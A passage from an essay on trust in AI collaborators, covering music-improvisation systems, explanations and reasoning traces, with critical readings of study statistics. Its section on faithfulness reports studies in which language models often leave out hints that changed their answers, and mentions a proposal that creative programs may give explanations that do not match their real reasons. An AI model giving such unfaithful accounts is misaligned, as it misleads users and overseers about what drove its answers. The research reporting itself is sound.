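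The face appears on a screen at standing height and bounces in time with the music. At low confidence it frowns, and its eyes point in different directions and never meet the player's. At high confidence it smiles, opens its eyes wide and looks straight at her. If confidence stays high, a glow pulses behind the face on the beat. The program updates the expression every half second. McCormack and colleagues deliberately kept the drawing crude because a player can take in a smile without thinking about it, and a more realistic face might lead her to credit the program with thoughts and feelings it doesn't have.

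They also tried sending information from the player to the network. A wristband recorded the player's skin conductance, which varies with emotion and effort, and the network received a high, medium or low reading at the start of each measure. This made no discernible difference to the network's predictions or to how people felt about playing with it. The researchers suspected that wrist movements had disturbed the sensor, because an earlier study that got useful readings from improvising pianists had put the sensor on the ankle.

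### The test with seven musicians

Seven experienced improvisers, some professionals and others serious amateurs, came to the studio to sing or to play saxophone, clarinet or keyboard. Each improvised with the drummer in four three-minute sessions, for a total of 28 sessions across the group. In one session the face showed the drummer's true confidence. In another the program reversed the value, so the face smiled when the network was unsure. In the other two the face had no features. A reversed face changes expression as often and as quickly as a truthful one, so any difference between these two conditions should come from the information, not the animation.

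The researchers told the musicians that the face showed how confident the program was in predicting what to play next, and was not a judgement on their playing. After each session, the musicians answered nine questions about flow. McCormack and colleagues averaged the answers to three of them, which covered the player's sense of control, whether playing was rewarding in itself, and whether the challenge matched the player's skill. Earlier research on live music had found these three questions the most informative, and the answers in this study also suggested that they were.

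| Musician | Reversed face | No features | Truthful face | Truthful minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 4.33 | +0.66 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 4.17 | 4.33 | +0.66 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 4.33 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 3.67 | −0.66 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 3.67 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 | +1.67 |
| Mean | 3.57 | 3.74 | 4.00 | +0.43 |

Mean flow scores were highest with a truthful signal and lowest with a false one, with no signal in between, the same order as in the invented example of the light that shows when a partner is ready. The individual results were much less consistent. Four musicians reported more flow with the truthful face than with the reversed one, two reported less, and one reported the same. Musician 7 accounts for more than half of the total difference, and without that musician the average gap between the two faces shrinks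 from 0.43 to 0.22. Each musician's score for each of these faces also comes from a single three-minute session, and changing one answer by one point changes the score by a third of a point.

McCormack and colleagues reported that the difference between the truthful and reversed faces was significant at the 99% level, but the scores in the table do not support this. A paired test on the seven differences gives a *p*-value of about 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large benefit, nothing, or a small harm. The researchers' own interval, 0.03 to 0.83, is narrower, but it only just excludes zero and does not fit a claim of 99% significance. Pairing the 28 sessions differently might narrow the interval, but with one score per musician in each condition the result is not significant.

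Two of the published differences also appear to be swapped. The paper reports a significant difference of 0.26 between no features and the reversed face, and a difference of 0.16 between the truthful face and no features. Calculated from the means, these differences are 0.17 and 0.26, and neither is significant in a paired test on the seven musicians.

If the real difference is as large as the one observed, and other musicians vary as much as these did, a study would need about 30 musicians for an 80% chance of detecting it. McCormack and colleagues tested only seven, so they had little chance of settling whether the difference is real. They were cautious about applying the result beyond the people they tested.

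The researchers also tested whether an audience could hear the difference. One of them, who has worked as an improvising saxophonist, recorded sixteen tracks with the drummer without knowing whether the face was truthful or reversed. The researchers randomly chose six tracks, three of each kind, and paired their opening minutes. They asked 100 people online which track in each pair was more interesting and which had the better balance between drums and saxophone. They excluded four people who failed simple checks, such as noticing which of two clips had no drums, leaving 96.

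Overall, 55% of the answers favoured the truthful recordings for balance and 53% for interest. Only the result for balance was significant. The published 55% is hard to reconcile with the balance scores for the three individual pairs, which were 51%, 65% and 60% and average nearly 59%. With 288 answers, 55% is borderline and 59% is clearly above chance. Neither figure is strong evidence that the face made the difference, because everyone heard the same three pairs of recordings by one player who had helped to create the system. A large audience can show that people prefer one particular recording to another, but attributing that preference to the face would have required many more recordings, by several players.

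### Confidence is different from readiness to follow

McCormack and colleagues did not measure trust or risk-taking, although both motivated their study. Flow is a reasonable sign of engagement but not of risk-taking, because a saxophonist can be completely absorbed in playing phrases she already knows well.

Using this kind of confidence to encourage risk could also have the opposite effect. The face shows how sure the network is about the next measure, given the last three. If the saxophonist plays a stock swing phrase like those in the training duets, the probabilities should bunch together, and the face will smile. If she plays something the network has rarely met, they will probably spread out, and the face will frown just as she takes the risk. She might take the frown for disapproval, even though the researchers have told her otherwise, and go back to stock phrases. Or she might take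 it as a warning that the drums are about to become erratic, and play something simpler for the program to work with. The study did not compare how adventurously people played under each face, so it can't show which reaction is more common.

A signal meant to encourage risk would have to show how the machine is likely to respond when the player does something unexpected. For instance, a designer could display how much the drumming changed the last time this happened. The player would also have to allow for a delay of up to two seconds, because the program writes a whole measure at a time and cannot react to a phrase until the next measure begins.

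In a later paper, *Design Considerations for Real-Time Collaboration with Creative Artificial Intelligence*, the same group (McCormack, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020) wrote that designers should aim for an appropriate level of trust, not the highest possible one. They suggested that a machine partner should let people observe how it behaves, how it works and what it is for. The drummer's face reveals a little about how it works. If the face is truthful, it should sometimes reduce the player's trust, since a frown means she shouldn't count on the drummer for the next few beats. She could then calibrate her trust from moment to moment, which she couldn't do from the drummer's overall record.

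Designers could also use channels other than a face on a screen. Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity*, reviewed 107 papers and listed the choices to make when designing a creative AI that communicates with its users: the channel, the timing, the type of message, its tone, and whether the machine volunteers information or waits for a request. They found research in which speech increased trust more than visual cues did. They added that people who create together in real time, such as improvising musicians, may need non-verbal cues.

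### Robot movements that announce the timing

Shimon, a robot built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, plays the marimba with four arms that slide along a rail. Hoffman and Weinberg (2011), in *Interactive improvisation with a robotic marimba player*, explain that an arm may take more than a second to reach the right bar, while the mallet strikes in less than a tenth of a second, so a pianist who sees the arm moving knows that a note is coming. The signal is hard to fake because the arm has to be in place before the robot can play the note.

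Hoffman and Weinberg tested whether pianists use a robot's movements to time their playing. Six pianists each played a seven-note phrase from the jazz tune "Jordu" 90 times. The robot, Shimon, answered each phrase with three chords, and the pianists tried to play a bass note exactly in time with each chord. In half of the trials, the robot kept to the pianist's tempo. In the other half, it might answer slightly too fast or too slowly. The pianists could see the robot in a third of the trials. In another third it played behind a screen, and in the rest they heard a synthesised marimba through headphones while the robot stood still.

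Seeing the robot made no difference when it kept to the tempo, because the pianists could keep counting. When the tempo might change, only the second chord was hard to predict, since the first always came on the beat and the pianists could time the third from the gap between the first two. On the second chord, they were off by an average of 129 milliseconds when they could see the robot and 163 when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The direction of their errors differed more clearly. They came in 75 milliseconds early on average when they couldn't see the robot and 17 milliseconds late when they could. Hoffman and Weinberg concluded that pianists react to the robot's movement if they can see it and otherwise try to guess. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test counted many trials by the same six people as separate observations.

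The pianists did worse when the robot was moving behind the screen than in any other condition, including the one with the synthesised marimba. They could hear the robot's motors and may have tried to time their notes by the noise, which was unreliable. An unintended cue from a machine can apparently be worse than no cue.

Hoffman and Weinberg also showed online viewers 30-second video clips of two pianists improvising with Shimon. The 21 viewers with usable answers rated the duos higher on ten of eleven scales when the pianist could see the robot. They thought the robot played better and seemed more inspired by the human, even though it used the same improvisation program throughout. Perhaps the pianists played more responsively when they could see the robot. But because the clips were video, the viewers may have been judging how the duos looked together as much as how they sounded.

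Shimon had no head at that time, but its builders later added one on a long neck that can bob to the beat and turn towards another player. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Music, body, and machine*, tested whether these movements help people keep up with changes of tempo. About a measure before the tempo changed, the head turned towards the pianist and then nodded at the new speed. Thirteen pianists played a melody they had learned while Shimon played the accompaniment. They did this with the robot moving its head and arms, moving only its arms, and keeping still.

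When the tempo changed, the pianists' notes were off by an average of 45 milliseconds when the robot moved its head and arms, 56 when it moved only its arms, and 58 when it didn't move. The improvement from adding head movement was statistically significant but small compared with a sixteenth note, which lasts about 136 milliseconds at this tempo. At a constant tempo, the errors were between 33 and 35 milliseconds whatever the robot did. The signal therefore helped only when the pianists had something to learn from it, as in the 2011 experiment.

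The robot's head also took up some of the players' attention. Eight of the thirteen said they had mostly watched the robot, and some found that the head distracted them from their own playing. Five concentrated on the sheet music, the keyboard or the sound. When nothing is about to change, head movement can distract players without helping them, so it might be better for the robot to keep its head still until it has a change to signal.

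Both experiments were about when the next note would come. They involved no creative risk, because the robot's part did not depend on how bold the pianist was, and in the 2024 study every gesture was programmed in advance. A human player breathes in or lifts an arm to prepare to play, so the gesture and the music come from the same intention. Gao and colleagues point out that Shimon's gestures have no such physical purpose. A programmer could make the robot's head signal a change that never comes, just as McCormack and colleagues reversed what their drummer's face showed. Researchers also know fairly little about which robot gestures people can recognise. According to *Creativity and Visual Communication from Machine to Musician* (2024), most work on gestures between people and robots has instead taught robots to recognise human gestures.

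### Chords on a screen before they sound

A nod can signal a change of speed, but it can't show which chord comes next. *ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that displays the chords the machine plans to play. A musician plays a melody on a keyboard, and the program adds chords. To find chords that fit, it generates a likely continuation of the melody along with its own part. The planned chords fall down the screen towards a picture of a piano, as notes do in the video game *Guitar Hero*, and sound when they reach it.

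In the tests, the player could see four beats ahead. Some chords on the screen are fixed, while others look faint because the program may still replace them if the melody changes unexpectedly. The player can choose how many beats ahead the program must fix its chords.

Six experienced musicians tried the system over video calls. Each played a 45-second session with standard settings, then eight more with one setting changed each time, and a final one with any settings they liked. In one of the eight, the program hid its upcoming chords. Five of the musicians found the music more interesting with the chords hidden, and the six split evenly over which version they enjoyed more. But five chose to see the chords in their final session.

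Half of the musicians turned off the metronome, and only two kept the default commitment of four beats. Scarlatos and colleagues think the musicians were giving up some surprise so they could anticipate the program. Surprise may itself be valuable in a creative partner, so showing the whole plan could have drawbacks as well as benefits. The musicians' comments also varied. One said the chords on the screen reminded them of the visual feedback human players give. Another struggled to keep the melody in time with chords that didn't appear on the screen, and a third hardly looked at the display.

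The commitment setting matters most for creative risk. Suppose the player jumps to a distant key while the program is committed for four beats. She can see immediately that the next four beats will stay in the old key, so at 120 beats a minute the clash will last two seconds. With no commitment, the program can change any chord until the moment it sounds, so it might follow her sooner, but she can't rely on what she sees. One musician complained that without commitment the program would "step on your toes", whereas another liked its last-minute chords. Three of the six chose no commitment for their final session.

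A machine committed to carrying out its plan is less able to respond, and the designer or the player has to decide how much responsiveness to give up. Human musicians face the same choice, but they can commit to some parts of the music and leave others open. A jazz pianist usually keeps to the length of the tune and the position of the beat but is free to change the chord, and his partners know which parts are fixed without a display.

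The display is also limited to the chords that the program will play if the melody continues roughly as predicted. If the saxophonist is considering a phrase in a distant key, she can't see how the program would respond until she starts playing it. A program could in principle display its responses to several possible melodies, but nobody could read that many chords in the middle of a phrase.

Showing the plan did not make up for a poor partner. The musicians also played with a version of the program trained without reinforcement learning, which would accompany them sensibly for a while and then produce erratic chords or long silences. Most of them disliked it even though they could see its chords in advance, and nobody chose it for the final session. They rated even the better versions only 2.7 out of 5 for how well the program adapted and for how much control they felt, although enjoyment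 averaged 4.3. These figures are rough because only six people took part. The finding that people differ in how much they want to see is probably the most reliable, since a few people who disagree are enough to show it.

### Talking about the music before and after

Musicians also discuss what they are going to play and argue afterwards about what went wrong. In *Explainable Computational Creativity*, Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues (2022) propose that creative programs take part in these conversations. Several of them had worked on the drummer, and they cite its face as an example of the simple communication they want during a performance. But they also want machines and people to exchange ideas and objections throughout the creative process.

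The main example is SpeakeSystem, a program that improvised live with the saxophonist Martin Speake for a BBC radio programme in 2015. Afterwards Speake, the program's designer and an audience member went through the recording together and wrote comments on it. Speake said that the program sometimes responded logically and at other times made no sense to him. The designer explained that it had a reset function, which Speake had not known about, that made it forget the player's patterns now and then. But the designer could describe only how the program worked in general, not what had happened inside it at any particular moment in the performance.

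A one-sentence explanation of the reset before the concert would have solved part of this problem, because the saxophonist could have recognised a sudden change as a loss of memory and played his idea again. Llano and colleagues suggest that the program could give such information itself during preparation. During the performance, the saxophonist might use a visual cue to ask it to challenge him instead of only responding. Afterwards, it could explain what it had been doing at a given point.

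They propose four features that would make this possible. The program needs a model of its partner, including the partner's goals and preferences, and a long-term memory of what the two have tried before. It should be able to argue for its ideas, so that people don't reject them before understanding them. And it should let people look at the steps and influences behind its choices. They illustrate all four with an invented conversation about a toothpaste advertisement, in which the program suggests a picture of someone gambling with teeth instead of money. An advertising executive finds the link to toothpaste too obscure. The program remembers that a slogan once made an abstract idea work, and proposes adding one. It also shows the executive a diagram of how it connected teeth with dice. The diagram gives the executive the idea of blending the two into one image, which becomes the final advertisement.

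The executive's contribution depended on seeing the connections, which a confidence score would not have revealed. Discussion can convey much more than a face or a nod. But it takes minutes, and Llano and colleagues accept that nobody in a live performance can stop to talk about the previous bar. Discussion therefore suits a design team or a duo in rehearsal better than a jazz duo on stage. Rezwana and Ford found a similar wish for discussion in two focus groups of people skilled in AI and design, who preferred exchanging feedback to one-way communication.

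Llano and colleagues did not test their proposal on users, and one part of it fits poorly with the reasoning behind the drummer. They hold that in creative work a program's explanations need not match what drove its choices, though they warn that unfaithful ones could endanger trust. In one of their examples, a program is asked about a quiet passage and replies that it was enjoying what its partner was playing. A musician who believed this would learn nothing accurate about why the program had stopped. A false explanation like this could mislead her for the rest of the tour, much longer than the two seconds a false smile might.

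### What musicians can hear without a display

Some improvisers doubt that a machine needs any of these channels. George Lewis, who created the improvising program Voyager, held that a trained improviser who has experience with a system can hear what kind of internal representation it uses. McCormack and colleagues describe this view in their 2020 paper and accept that people may get some of the shared awareness a team needs from the music alone. That would explain why the display made so little difference to some of the seven musicians. But each musician had only twelve minutes with the drummer, far less experience than Lewis had in mind. And even an expert listener, the saxophonist who played with SpeakeSystem, could tell that something had changed but not what it was.

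An ensemble in England had more time with its machine. In *Jess+*, Vear and Benerradi (2024) describe an AI system they designed for one disabled and two non-disabled musicians to improvise with. The system controls a commercially made robot arm, which draws on paper or gestures in the air but makes no music. The musicians use its movements as a score. A microphone picks up their playing, and sensors measure the brain activity and skin conductance of Jess, the disabled musician. Seven neural networks turn these signals into streams of numbers. The program follows one stream at a time, switching between them at random, and uses the current value to select a gesture from a library. It chooses details such as the gesture's speed and size at random. A sudden loud sound interrupts whatever the arm is doing.

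The gestures are therefore a poor guide to what is happening inside the program. A circle may be large and fast by chance. The musicians still came to feel that the robot was making music with them, and Vear and Benerradi say they cannot be certain how the system produced this effect.

Part of the answer may lie in how the team introduced the robot. *Towards a Hierarchy of Trust in Human-AI Music-Making*, by Hazzard, Vear and Moroz, describes five workshops in which the researchers tried to build trust from the ground up, starting with the people. They chose three musicians who had played together before and developers who were also musicians. They worked in an untidy room with no audience and encouraged everyone to play around, even attaching a glove or a cat toy to the robot's arm. They answered questions about the design openly and never had a person secretly control the robot. The musicians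 could also suggest gestures for its library. The researchers then paid attention to how the robot's behaviour affected the group and each musician's confidence in what she had to offer.

This approach makes the machine less opaque without any display during the performance. The musicians knew roughly what the arm could do and had helped decide this, although the developers sometimes struggled to explain why it did a particular thing. While playing, the musicians need no extra attention beyond what it takes to follow the arm. However, the approach requires five workshops and a team of researchers, which few bands could afford.

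Of all these studies, this one has the most direct evidence about trust and risk, because the musicians talked about both. Clare, one of the three, said trust means believing that everybody will respond to you and being allowed to make mistakes or try something unexpected. Deirdre, who at first thought she had to do what the robot told her, said the experience had "made me a freer improviser than I was". However, the three musicians already trusted one another, and they worked with researchers who wanted the project to succeed. Hazzard and colleagues call their model exploratory and non-validated. The study also has no comparison group, and an ensemble might have said much the same after five relaxed workshops with a mechanical arm that made purely random gestures.

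One part of the story is harder to explain by a friendly atmosphere. Twice the team discovered that the robot had stopped responding to the musicians because the microphone level was too low. The musicians' trust in the researchers did not carry over to the machine, which they said they would not consider trustworthy unless it listened and responded to them. They had noticed that something was wrong, much as Lewis would have predicted, but they could not hear the cause. Clare experienced the fault as a partner who had switched off, and said it felt awful: "I put my trust in you and it's not being reciprocated." A small meter showing the incoming sound level would have let her see that somebody only needed to turn up the microphone.

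## Giving reasons: explanations, reasoning traces and misplaced trust

A meter can show that a microphone is too quiet, but not why a chatbot recommended one pilot over another. Language models can produce text that looks like a reason. The fullest version is the reasoning trace, which the model writes while working towards its answer. The trace can also be summarised, sometimes by another model. A model can also write an explanation afterwards to justify its answer.

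Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the trace, the model might work out that 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, that 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and that 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. A summary might mention only that the model used Euclid's algorithm. An explanation written afterwards could present the same working more tidily, but a model that starts from the answer can often write an equally tidy explanation for a wrong answer.

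In 2026 the leading developers show either summaries of their models' reasoning or nothing. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. A programmer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but by default the newest models return no reasoning text. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary only on request, as does Google with its Gemini models. Users of a product built on these models therefore see a summary only if its builder has turned summaries on. But anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developer has published the numbers that make up its network, can read the whole trace.

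Part of the motive is commercial, because a competitor could train its own model on another company's traces, a practice known as distillation. To prevent this, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces restrictions on how customers can reuse reasoning records. Whether users lose much from this deliberate opacity depends on what an explanation is supposed to do for them.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

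Designers often add explanations to make people trust a system more, which helps only if people trusted it too little before. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the problems of trusting too much and trusting too little both became apparent in the 1980s. Researchers found that people followed computerised advice even when it was clearly wrong, while in other cases operators' distrust of their control systems contributed to accidents. Some researchers then began to aim for calibrated trust, but according to the review, interest in this grew more slowly than interest in promoting trust.

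An invented example shows how one of the two aims can be met without the other. A model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and a reader who can't check the answers accepts or rejects each one.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 30 | 10 |
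| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Correct judgements | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The reader accepts 50 answers with no explanation and 70 with the persuasive one, so a measure of her overall trust would rise. But ten of the 20 extra answers are right and ten are wrong, so she still judges only 60 of the 100 correctly. With the informative explanation, she accepts 50 answers and judges 80 correctly. A researcher who measured only her trust in the model would choose the persuasive explanation.

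*False trust* means accepting a machine's answer or action when it is wrong. With no explanation, 40% of the answers the reader accepts are wrong, compared with 43% with the persuasive explanation and 20% with the informative one.

The effect of persuasion also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers were right, and the reader accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before. The persuasive explanation would then raise her correct judgements from 60 to 76, because 18 of the 20 extra answers she accepted would be right. She would still be worse at catching the wrong answers, accepting six of the ten instead of four.

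### How closely explanation and trust go together

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was about 0.20, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in some parts of the paper and weak in others, but it is weak by their own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3.

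The results varied widely between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. If their estimate of the spread is right, the true correlation in another study of this kind would usually fall between 0 and 0.37. Explanations may therefore barely affect trust in some settings, while in others the link is about as strong as the one between trust and risk-taking among colleagues.

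The variation may be partly because people also look for signs of goodwill. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, their trust rested more on benevolence than on ability.

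The average is a limited guide to language models. Most of the studies concerned other kinds of AI, such as decision trees and networks that classify data. A third of the studies measured trust through interviews or observation, which are hard to convert into a correlation. And a correlation with trust can't show whether people were right to trust the system. Atf and Lewis quote researchers who hold that understanding a system may well lead people to distrust it, and that the system should simply let them decide. Some researchers also argue that an unexplained system can be more trustworthy than an explained one.

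### What people accept when they cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants were high-school graduates, recruited online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a fixed three dollars.

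Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers. Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning traces, and another saw summaries of the traces by a second model. The other two groups saw explanations that a third model had written after the fact. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
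|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues scored appropriate trust by how often people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

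Their figures support this only in part. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who read it became better at telling them apart. They also made as many correct judgements as people who read both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in the invented example, though it raised acceptance of right answers more.

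Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, so the experiment does not establish that it works better than a trace. The idea is still promising, because people plausibly reject more wrong answers when they have read the case against them.

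The helpfulness ratings are a clearer warning about traces. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 57% of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 56% when they found the trace helpful. A confusing trace may have usefully alerted people to a possible error. But some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

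How well people judged the AI's answers also depended on how much they already knew. Those who knew the answer immediately judged about 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation. Those who thought they could solve the problem given more time judged only 47% correctly with no explanation and 52% with a summary, but 64% with arguments on both sides. These subgroups are smaller still, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that people who partly understand a problem most need help, and that a short, fluent summary may not help them.

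Palod and colleagues fixed the error rate at 50% so that misplaced trust would be easy to see. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and people who use a better model will see fewer wrong answers. They will therefore accept fewer wrong answers, but they will also have less practice at noticing them.

### Missing steps and confident wording

A reader can catch a wrong answer by finding the flaw in the reasoning, and some flaws are much easier to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with reasoning they had checked, left some of it intact, and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They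 also varied how certain the wording sounded.

Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the cases where the reasoning was sound. Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. They were also the hardest flaw for the AI models tested on the same task to detect. Missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning that six models had produced themselves, although some of these steps may have been too obvious to spell out.

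People who read flawed reasoning trusted the system less if they noticed an error. Those who reported one rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed it averaged 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). This suggests that readers adjust their trust only to the errors they notice, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who disagrees with a verdict may search harder for mistakes in the argument for it. Agreement with the verdict was strongly correlated with trust in the system (.82).

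Confident wording made participants less critical. They reported an error in 41% of cases when the wording was confident and 50% when it was cautious, though their stated trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed reasoning, so they probably include the sound cases, and part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, a confident tone did not indicate how good the reasoning was, unlike the drummer's face when it showed the network's true confidence. Listeners in a meeting usually can't tell whether a speaker's confident tone reflects the quality of the reasoning.

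### When trust falls but behaviour stays the same

Making people more sceptical may not be enough to change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and lists points from the papers that the answer left out, which should help readers notice the missing steps they often overlook.

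The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two drafts by a language model, both about 300 words long and based on four papers about Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers.

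Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference. To measure reliance, the researchers compared each draft before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means the person made no substantive changes. Reliance averaged 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so people did not edit the model's text more with PaperTrail, even though they trusted the model less. The difference in reliance was not significant, but a study of 26 people could easily have missed a modest effect.

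Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several explanations. Participants were advised to spend about twenty minutes on each task, the chatbot was slow, and they found PaperTrail cluttered and harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The measure of reliance also has a weakness, because it counts changes to the text whether or not they were needed. It therefore treats a scientist who carefully checks a claim, finds it correct and leaves it alone the same as one who never looks at it.

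The result is less surprising under Mayer and colleagues' model, in which people act on trust when it exceeds the risk they see. Nobody was going to publish these drafts, so the risk was low, and even reduced trust may have been enough for people to leave the text as it was. The alternative was to read four technical papers and rewrite the draft. People who doubt a colleague's work but have no time to redo it often hand it in anyway. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar finding from 1994, when information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

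### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reason a model gives for its answer can be clear, complete and convincing without being what led to that answer. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. A faithful reason can still lead to a wrong answer, and a model can reach the right answer for one reason but state another.

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons, so they usually supply one by adding a hint to the prompt. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers then ask the question again but add that an expert thinks the answer is C. If the model now chooses C, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude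 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

Young then put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models with the same kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The least faithful model acknowledged the hints 39.7% of the time, and the most faithful did so 89.9% of the time. The models acknowledged 54% of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user, but 36% of those that played on their tendency to be consistent.

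These rates depend partly on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. For hints about agreeing with the user, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance. The higher figures from 2026 are therefore not good evidence that models have become more honest since 2025. The choice of method is less likely to explain the wide gaps between models, since Young tested all of them in the same way.

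Faithfulness can also depend on whether a hint is helpful or harmful. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A person reading these traces would rarely see that a hint had helped the model, and might conclude that it had solved the puzzles unaided.

For most users, the comparison between the trace and the answer matters more. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A less sinister explanation may be that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list what had influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The leading developers offer summaries of the traces,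 and a good summary might mention the hint, but Young's figures don't cover summaries. Because those developers withhold the raw traces, outside researchers can't run the same test on their newest models.

An unfaithful trace may leave out the fact that would help the reader calibrate her trust. If she knew that the model had chosen C because an expert had suggested it, she could ask how reliable the expert was. If she sees a page of plausible chemistry instead, she has no reason to ask. Young cites researchers who argue that a trace can still help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't fully match what happens inside the model. But a teammate deciding whether to rely on a particular recommendation needs a more faithful trace than that.

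### From judging answers to working in a team

The people in these experiments worked alone, and most of them judged finished answers. A team has more chances to notice an error. If each of four members independently had a 39% chance of noticing a missing step, at least one would notice it about 86% of the time. But if each also had a 16% chance of objecting to sound reasoning, at least one would object about half the time, so the team would still have to discuss who was right. Real teammates also share assumptions and influence one another, which makes them less likely to catch what the others miss.

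A team member who notices an error also has to speak up. Park and colleagues asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained a mistake. In a meeting, members may not be asked, and one who suspects a missing step has to interrupt colleagues who like the conclusion. Doing so takes psychological safety, which none of these experiments measured.

Arguments on both sides might also help a team use an AI's information when its recommendation is wrong. In the pilot-selection task of Zercher and colleagues, the partly informed chatbot recommended the wrong candidate but had facts that the team needed. If it had also argued against its own recommendation, the team might have discussed those facts as reasons to reconsider, instead of wondering whether to believe them. Nobody has tested this in that task.

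Creative work differs more, because it often has no right answer to accept or reject. For the saxophonist, false trust would mean relying on the machine to follow her into a distant key when it will stay in the current one. An explanation of the machine's earlier choice helps her only if it improves her guess about the next one, so it has to accurately reflect how the machine made that earlier choice.

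Faithfulness matters less when the team only wants ideas to build on. The advertising executive in the example by Llano and colleagues took her idea from a diagram that linked teeth with dice. The blended image would have been just as good if the program had drawn the diagram afterwards.

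## Learning to trust a machine from its record

People usually trust a colleague because they have worked with her and she has rarely let them down, and seldom because she has fully explained how she thinks. A machine also builds up a record, so people might learn to trust one in the same way, even when nobody can explain its decisions.

### Familiarity in place of transparency

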